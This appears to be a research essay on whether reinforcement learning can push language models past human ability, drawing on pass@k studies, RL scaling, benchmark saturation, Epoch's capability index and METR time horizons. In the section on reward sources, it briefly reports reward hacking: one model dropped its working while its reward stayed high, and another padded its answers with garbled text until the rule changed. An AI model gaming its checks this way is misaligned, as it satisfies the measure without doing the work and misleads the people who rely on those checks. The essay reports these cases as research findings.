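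Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the written working of a stronger one, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at every number of attempts tested. Imitation thus extended this model's abilities where RL had not, the opposite of what one would expect from the imitation-only claim. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had learned its reasoning through RL and started from a much larger base model.

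The conclusion applies to the methods and models of early 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. They suggest better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over many turns.

### What happened with more training, or with help

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ant Group and several Chinese universities, reports the same measurement in a much larger project. The researchers applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model, without first training it on worked solutions. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while success on one attempt kept climbing. The researchers call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening.

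If the early rise is real, RL doesn't always narrow what a model can solve, but the model didn't necessarily acquire new skills. The base model seldom wrote out its reasoning step by step, and training gradually raised the limit on its reasoning from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The model may have solved some new problems because it had learned to keep working on them. Tang and colleagues describe the new solutions as dormant abilities and call the model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on RL. The levelling-off is consistent with such a bound, but it could also come from the training problems or from a test with few unsolved problems left. They didn't test for this bound directly, for example by removing a technique from the pretraining text.

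Cai and colleagues dealt with the missing signal by supplying a few solutions. Before each of three rounds of training, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find out which ones were just within or just beyond its reach. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, the model learned to imitate them, and ordinary RL followed. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The averages hide large differences between models, as their results on AIME 2024 show:

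| Model | Pass@256 before | After plain RL | After RL with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Plain RL made two of the models much worse at 256 attempts and one much better, so RL doesn't always cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. But the contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The score in the last row is also suspiciously low for a model that DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions from a strong reasoning model, so some models may have scored below their ability because of the test conditions.

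The researchers counted 538 problems across all the tests that the models could not solve before training with a teacher. After this training, the models could solve 226 of them, but the total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which means that the models could no longer solve 38 problems they had been able to solve before. This is good evidence that a model can gain abilities it did not start with, but the first examples of the new reasoning came from a teacher rather than from trial and error.

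Longer RL training may also give a model abilities its base model lacks. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and co-workers, as evidence that long and carefully controlled RL can expand what a model can solve. A September 2026 study of a small model first showed that a short period of RL had changed little, then found a weaker result than the one Cai and colleagues describe.

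### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten features. The ones it strengthened were active mostly at arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps.

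The scores show a similar pattern. After RL, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the apparent gain came from presenting answers in a form that the checking program could read. The researchers reproduced the gain without RL by strengthening the same features in the original model, which then scored 19.2% in the required format and 33.3% in any format.

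They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before RL when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. The pre-RL model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. These problems are easy, and its average chance of solving one on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so the result is weak evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

Another comparison suggests that RL adds more on harder problems. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached through RL. On MATH-500, a harder test, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. In a longer run of 2,000 steps on the smaller model, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real improvement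 in reasoning.

### Skills that the base model lacked

Artificial puzzles allow a cleaner test, because researchers can leave a skill out of the RL training and see whether the model acquires it anyway. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes such a test with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with the four-number patterns built on that form. Before RL, a small Qwen model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After RL on the remaining puzzles, it solved the kinds that had been removed, first with three numbers and later with four.

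*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that RL can teach a model a new way to combine skills if the model has first learned each skill well by imitation. The task was to combine information in the prompt with memorized facts. When a model had first learned the component skills, RL gave it a lead over the version without RL that persisted at 512 attempts. When a model had instead learned the combined task by imitation, without a good grasp of the components, RL only made its successes more frequent, and the version without RL had caught up by 32 attempts.

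A missing component is harder to acquire. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on basic operations for organizing data, then tested them on a structure that also required an operation they had not practised, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The training helped little on this structure, and only modestly when the researchers described familiar tasks in everyday language.

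On this evidence, RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, including in ways it almost never tried before. This goes beyond making old solutions more frequent, but it falls short of what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which is acquiring an ability that no source had even part of. All three experiments used narrow tasks, so they can't settle how far such combinations can go. Most new mathematics also combines known techniques, so a model that could only combine existing skills could still produce a great deal that is new.

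### What a thousand attempts can show

The conclusion that RL adds nothing rests mainly on pass@k at large k, which is hard to interpret because any model that gives every possible token some probability will eventually write any proof. So will a program that picks tokens at random, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would write a given 100-token solution only about once in 10^470 attempts. The claim that a solution already exists in the base model is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible for researchers to run.

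Lucky guesses are a problem even at those numbers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Some of the AIME scores that Cai and colleagues report are no higher than these chance rates. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. Their programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

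A failure at large k is also ambiguous. If training reduces a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.002 to 0.0001 per attempt, there is a more than 90% chance that 1,024 attempts will all fail. The test can't distinguish this model from one that has lost the solution altogether, although more training might easily raise the first model's chance again.

On long tasks, it is harder to distinguish sharpening an existing ability from adding a new one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises success on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, and pass@1024 on the whole task rises from 0.1% to almost 100%. The base model could already do each step, so whether RL has taught it something new depends on whether one measures ability by steps or by whole tasks.

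### A limit at the base model is not a limit at the human level

Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models, not with people. Even if RL could only make a base model's rare successes common, those successes might already be better than anything a person has done. Suppose a base model wrote a valid proof of an unsolved conjecture once in 5,000 attempts, and RL on other problems raised this to once in ten. By the strictest reading of pass@k, RL would have added no ability, but the model would have proved a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove.

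In the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. Its network trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Training on human games had therefore given the move some probability, but AlphaGo needed search and a way of judging positions to identify it as good.

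No one has shown how often language models' rare outputs include superhuman solutions, and the frequency surely differs by subject. A base model may also fail at a problem in any practical number of attempts, and then neither RL nor more sampling will help. Which problems are out of reach depends on the base model and has no fixed relation to what people can do. In *Ring-Zero*, a larger base model raised the limit without any change in the human level. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps of RL, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached only 72% after 5,200 steps.

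The finding that RL adds little is also hard to reconcile with the imitation-only claim, which assumes that RL can take a model further than imitation can. If RL only selects from what the base model could already write, then the base model could already produce any superhuman result from a reasoning model through imitation alone. If RL does create new abilities, the text no longer sets the limit. Neither case implies that a model trained first on text and then by RL must stay at the human level.

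### Who or what gives the reward

How far RL can go also depends on the source of the reward. Suppose a human rater compares two proofs, one with a subtle gap. If the rater misses the gap, they rate the proofs equally, and training doesn't favour the sound one. If the flawed proof is easier to read, the rater may even prefer it, and training then makes such gaps more common. Raters can reward only what they recognize as better, which is the limit Silver and Sutton described.

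This limit is still above the raters' ability to do the task, because it is often easier to recognize a good solution than to find one. Many mathematicians can follow a proof they could not have discovered. A model trained on their judgements could therefore surpass them at finding proofs, but not at catching subtleties that they all miss.

The reward model, which scores most attempts instead of human raters, introduces further errors. As training changes the language model, its attempts become less like the ones that people rated, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this problem and adds that AI raters also have biases, such as a preference for their own writing.

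A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a measurement, or a program's tests if they cover everything the program should do.

Much of the RL in these studies, however, uses a weaker check, which compares the model's response with an answer key. Tang and colleagues relied on reference answers throughout, first using a simple matching program to compare responses with them and later using another language model. An answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved, so it can't be used to reward a model for solving one that no one has. The model can still practise on solved problems and then apply its skill to unsolved ones.

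Automatic checks also reward only what they measure. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average response to the training problems fell from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give answers without any working. It still wrote out normal solutions to problems outside the training set. A model in the *Ring-Zero* project added endless garbled text after its answers until the researchers changed the format rule to require a proper ending. Both models satisfied the check without doing what its designers wanted, and harder tasks offer more ways to do this.

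### How much more RL buys

If RL does add ability, a further question is how much each increase in computing power gains. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, presents a formula for predicting a model's success rate R from the computing power C spent on RL:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the asymptote, which the success rate approaches but never reaches. At C = C_mid, the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 processor-hours, the model scores 40% after 10,000 hours, 56.4% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in processor-hours adds only about 3 percentage points.

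Khatri and colleagues developed the formula in experiments that used more than 400,000 processor-hours, and measured success on 1,000 problems that resembled the training problems but were kept out of training. The asymptote in each fit therefore describes one model, one training method and one kind of problem. The formula doesn't include the human level. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the size of the model mattered most. A much larger model used a sixth of the RL computing power to match and then surpass one with 8 billion parameters.

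Typical training runs may also end too far from an asymptote for researchers to locate it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measurements almost perfectly. In mathematics, both also gave reliable predictions for up to twice the computing power used in the fit, but predictions for programming and planning varied more. Performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. The simpler formula must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but the data don't show where.

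The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL was already close to the point where further gains would take far more computing power. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting o1 use 100 times as much computing power to answer each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase.

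Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each full step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. By other researchers' estimates, an equal gain from longer answers would take about 1,000 times as much, so from RL it would take about a million times as much. One reason RL needs so much more is that a model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information, while in pretraining it can learn from every token.

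Early RL was still good value because it added only about 1% to the cost of training a model. That changes once developers spend as much on RL as on pretraining, as xAI seemed to have done with Grok 4 by July 2025. From there, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that no developer could afford another gain the size of a GPT generation from RL alone. He also attributed most of the improvement in reasoning models to the longer reasoning they learned through RL, which makes every answer more expensive.

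Ord's estimate rests on a chain of rough equivalences and a few published charts, some of which have no numbers on the axis for computing power. A small error in a slope becomes very large over a millionfold range. Overall measures of capability have also kept rising at the faster pace that began around the time of the first reasoning models. Ord's figures describe how much computing power further gains from RL require with the methods of 2024 and 2025, but developers can also improve the methods or start from a stronger base model.

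## Do overall measures of capability flatten near the top of the human range?

If something held language models near the human level, measures of their overall ability should rise towards that level and then flatten. But flattening alone would be weak evidence, because scores also flatten near a test's maximum.

### Why scores flatten near 100%

Researchers who analyse tests often assume that scores follow a logistic curve:

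score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, in the same units. The table shows five models, each more able than the last by one unit, on an easy test (D = 0) and a hard one (D = 4).

| Ability (C) | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The steps in ability are all equal, but on the easy test the first step adds 23 percentage points and the last adds only 3, while on the hard test the gains grow from 3 points to 23. Progress therefore seems to have almost stopped if measured only by the easy test, and to be speeding up if measured only by the hard one.

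This flattening often happens close to the human level because of how tests are written, not because of the models. The people who write a test usually have to know the right answers, so on many tests qualified people score near the top. On GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, qualified annotators scored 96.8%, according to a table of human results from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group. A model that improved at a steady pace would gain fewer points as it approached 96.8%, so its scores would seem to flatten at the human level.

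Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, stop separating the best models from each other. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the top five scores on each. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is small compared with the noise, S is close to 1. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93% give S = 0.70 under their default settings, which they count as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

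S can also be high when the best models cluster at a low score. On the same benchmark, scores of 45% and 43% would give 0.92, even though both models fail most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to tell from saturation in practice. Their count can therefore include benchmarks that no longer separate the best models but that those models have not mastered.

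They decided against defining saturation by human scores. For many benchmarks, nobody has measured how well people do, or researchers have measured it inconsistently. A benchmark can also keep separating models after they pass the human score, which couldn't happen if that score were a ceiling, because the best models would all stop there.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with hidden ones. This is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks saturate because the answers leak into the training text, although only eight of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. Benchmarks written by experts saturated less than those written by crowd workers.

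### Joining many tests on one scale

A scale that covers both easy and hard tests can avoid the problem of the maximum score. The best-known attempt is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI explains that its method gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with capability. Software then uses an S-shaped curve like the one above to search for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores.

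This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. In the table above, the easy test hardly separates the two best models, but the hard one places them a full unit apart. An early version combined results from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives the record holders at several dates. Most of the scores come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's page on that model, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the latest record.

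| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched the record, as the newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195*. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch's trend line predicted about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the prediction. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method in 2026 (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), and scores from different methods may not be exactly comparable.

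The record score has twice slowed enough to suggest a ceiling, but large gains followed both times. In the 11 months after GPT-4, it rose by only 0.3 points. Between late April and the start of September 2026, it rose by less than one point, to 162.5, and fell almost 3 points behind the trend.

### Did progress slow down or speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked whether progress had changed pace. Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), and two indices it built, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to curves that rise without limit as they approach a finite date.

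The curves were compared by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date and checking its predictions for the following six months. The test was then repeated with later dates. This is a stricter test than closeness of fit, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but not on WeirdML. For those three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

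None of the eight curves that Epoch tried levels off towards a ceiling, so Epoch did not directly test the shape that the forum reader's claim predicts. But two of them could be less steep in a later stretch than in an earlier one. If progress had slowed markedly by early 2026, one of those two would probably have fit the data best, with a less steep later stretch.

A single straight line best fitted progress on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so this measure did not flatten either. Epoch suggests that progress did not speed up because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

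The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and which suit RL with verifiable rewards. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. The speedup fits Silver and Sutton's view that learning from outcomes takes models further than imitation does, but it isn't a clean test of that view because developers also began to let models use much more computing power for each answer in the same few months.

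### Where people fall on the scale

None of this shows where the human level is. In early 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to locate it by entering groups of people into Epoch's method as if they were models. The researchers collected published human benchmark scores, sorted them into groups and estimated each group's capability.

Their estimates use an older version of the scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.81 and Claude 3 Opus slightly more than 1.54. On the ECI those two models are 23.5 points apart, so one unit on the older scale is worth about 18.5 ECI points. This gives a rough conversion:

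ECI ≈ 150 + 18.5 × (capability − 2.81)

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores used | Rough ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | 3 | 108 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | 127 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | 145 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 2 | 153 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | 182 |

According to the lab, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, had not passed the committee of experts. By the conversion above, newer models reached the committee's level around the end of 2025. The lab extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

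Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, far above the committee but about 8 points below the top performers. Conversions based on other pairs of models differ slightly and put the top level between about 176 and 184. Epoch's trend line would reach 182 in late 2027, close to the lab's forecast. If scores rose at the same pace from the current record, a model would reach 182 by the middle of that year.

The human estimates are much less certain than this arithmetic makes them look. The level for top performers comes from two results. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The medallist's score covered all levels of MATH, but the lab entered it as a score on the hardest level. Neither result comes from research mathematics, programming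 or science, where people most want to know whether models surpass the best specialists.

The other groups have similar problems. The generalists include a single computer science student, who scored 40% on MATH, and people with doctoral training who answered questions outside their own fields on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. The people with doctoral training scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. One of the committee's two results is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test score.

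The lab also had to leave out eight of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average person scored above both the generalists and the experts. Most scores for average people came from common-sense tests, which people find easy but models long did poorly on. The method therefore treated those tests as very difficult and rated average people as highly capable for passing them.

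The lab says its claim that models have passed domain experts covers only closed technical questions, on which real experts with limited time did worse than the leading models. It was replying to a commenter who objected that domain experts still have jobs. The lab's reading of the data is fair. The scale compares people and models on one kind of task, so a model that scores above the experts may still be worse at their work.

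With those cautions, the record score has shown no lasting slowdown at any human level it has passed. It stalled for most of a year at about the level of a skilled generalist, between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then rose faster than before. It passed the levels of domain experts and committees of experts with no visible change of pace.

The scale also gives some weak evidence about imitation. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year and ended in February 2025 with GPT-4.5 at 137.6, between the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Models trained mostly by imitation had thus not reached the experts' level by then, but the line had not flattened. Epoch ended it because it counts every later model as a reasoning model, and another 15 months at the same pace would have brought the line to 145. Many of the non-reasoning models had also had RL from human ratings, so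 they aren't pure imitators.

Results for base models would be better evidence. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity would separate the contribution of pretraining from that of RL, but it would still measure only how well a model predicts text, and models surpassed people at that years ago.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

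Another way to avoid a maximum score is to measure how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. For most tasks, it calculates the length by averaging the times of those who succeeded.

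The models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and α and β are fitted constants. Both sides are zero when p is one half, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β) minutes.

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes on METR's original tasks and 214 minutes on a larger set introduced in January 2026, so the estimate depends a good deal on which tasks are used. In the January estimates, the horizon doubled about every three months for models released since 2024. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

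When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and few come close to that. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just five of them and used estimates for the rest.

A model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can depend heavily on one or two tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 8-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 47 hours, which is longer than any task METR has. If the model instead succeeds on 65% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 28 hours. With 31 tasks, that difference of five percentage points is only one or two tasks.

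Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The end of the chart therefore reflects the limited supply of long tasks rather than the models' abilities, so it can't show whether progress continued.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found a problem lower on the scale. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

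They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those METR has now should follow the same pattern. Difficulty might rise steeply with length among tasks that take several weeks, which would slow the growth of the horizon even if models kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty hardly rose at all, the horizon would increase sharply.

METR measures time horizons in human working time, but no number of hours marks the human maximum, because people can work on a project for years. A horizon of 16 hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a competent professional two working days. These professionals are new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and they aren't the best in their fields. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

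### The case that the curve is already bending

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit the rise had already begun to slow when they published in February 2026.

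METR had rejected sigmoid curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues replied that the data now extended past the steepest part of the curve. They presented their sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

The simple sigmoid was wrong within months. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 137 minutes. Since the curve typically misses the data by about 5 minutes, its ceiling can't be much above five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released on the date of the preprint, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, but raising the ceiling in proportion brings it only to about seven and a half hours.

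Part of the reason is that Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. An error of 5 minutes is larger than GPT-4's whole horizon but a small fraction of GPT-5's, so the last few models largely determined the shape of the curve. Those models happened to improve by similar numbers of minutes, which looks like the straight middle part of a sigmoid.

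Their other proposal is more interesting and harder to test. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of training in reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Ge and colleagues estimated that b passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that r would do so in June 2026. They also proved that a product of several such curves whose inflection points are spread over time can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this account, the exponential trend has depended on a series of new techniques and will end if no more arrive.

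This forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. So far it has been too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would have reached about four hours by February 2026, or six and a half hours starting from 214 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice the higher figure, although such estimates have wide margins of error.

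METR's chart can't show whether the plateau began after July 2026, but the ECI offers indirect evidence. Its record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, when the two-part curve should have been flattening. The ECI doesn't measure task length, and two or three releases are too few to establish a trend. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that progress stalled in the second half of 2026.

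The broader idea, that each technique stops producing gains and needs a successor, could still be true. But it is a claim about research, and neither formula contains a term for human ability. If progress did level off when RL for reasoning stopped producing gains, it could do so at any level of capability.

### Why an index without a human anchor can't settle the question

How much a curve bends depends on the scale. Across largely the same models, the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. The two trends agree when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from METR's results, without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly.

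Neither shape is more correct than the other, because the ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-curve. A different assumption could keep the models in the same order but widen the gaps between weaker models and narrow the gaps between stronger ones, and the same progress would then seem to approach a limit. A straight line on the ECI is therefore weak evidence against a gradual slowdown, and a bend would be weak evidence for a ceiling.

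If progress stopped completely, so that new models did no better than old ones even on hard tests with plenty of room for improvement, the line would be flat on any scale that ranked the models correctly. Neither of the ECI's lulls lasted a year.

But even continued improvement doesn't show that a model has surpassed the best people. Epoch defines its scale by two AI models, so a score of 174 can't be compared with human performance until people take the same tests. The lab made a first attempt at this, with 14 human scores in all. Much better evidence would come from testing the best specialists in each field on the hardest current benchmarks, with the same tools as the models and enough time to do well.

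Even with more human scores, an overall score would average over the differences in what people and models find hard. A model could score above the top performers overall and still lose to the best person in some fields, or score below them and already beat everyone at a few tasks. The claim that human text limits models concerns the best person at a given task, so the evidence has to come from direct comparisons on individual tasks.

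## In which tasks do models exceed the best people, and in which do they not?

Mathematics offers the clearest comparisons between models and the best people, because a proof is either valid or invalid and a computer can often check it. In July 2025, the best secondary-school students could still outscore the leading models on a contest paper. By November 2026, a model had helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

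### Problems with known answers

Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In *openai claiming gold medal results*, a forum thread opened by Jiang (2025), another member reported that three former medallists had awarded OpenAI's model 35 points out of 42. Five students got all 42 points.

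The models' and students' conditions were also hard to compare. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*. Models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting a group of students work separately and hand in their best paper.

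Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98% on the corrected Tier 4.

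OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to some of its problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign that this access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen and 25% of those it had. The difference could be chance.

Nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4. The nearest comparison is a competition that Epoch AI held in 2025 with problems mostly from the easier tiers. Eight teams of mathematicians had four and a half hours each. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved about 22%. However, about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team.

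The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems knew the answers, so a perfect score would show only that a model can match each of them on their own problems. To show that it is better at mathematics than the best specialist, a model would have to solve a problem that specialists couldn't.

### Problems that nobody had solved

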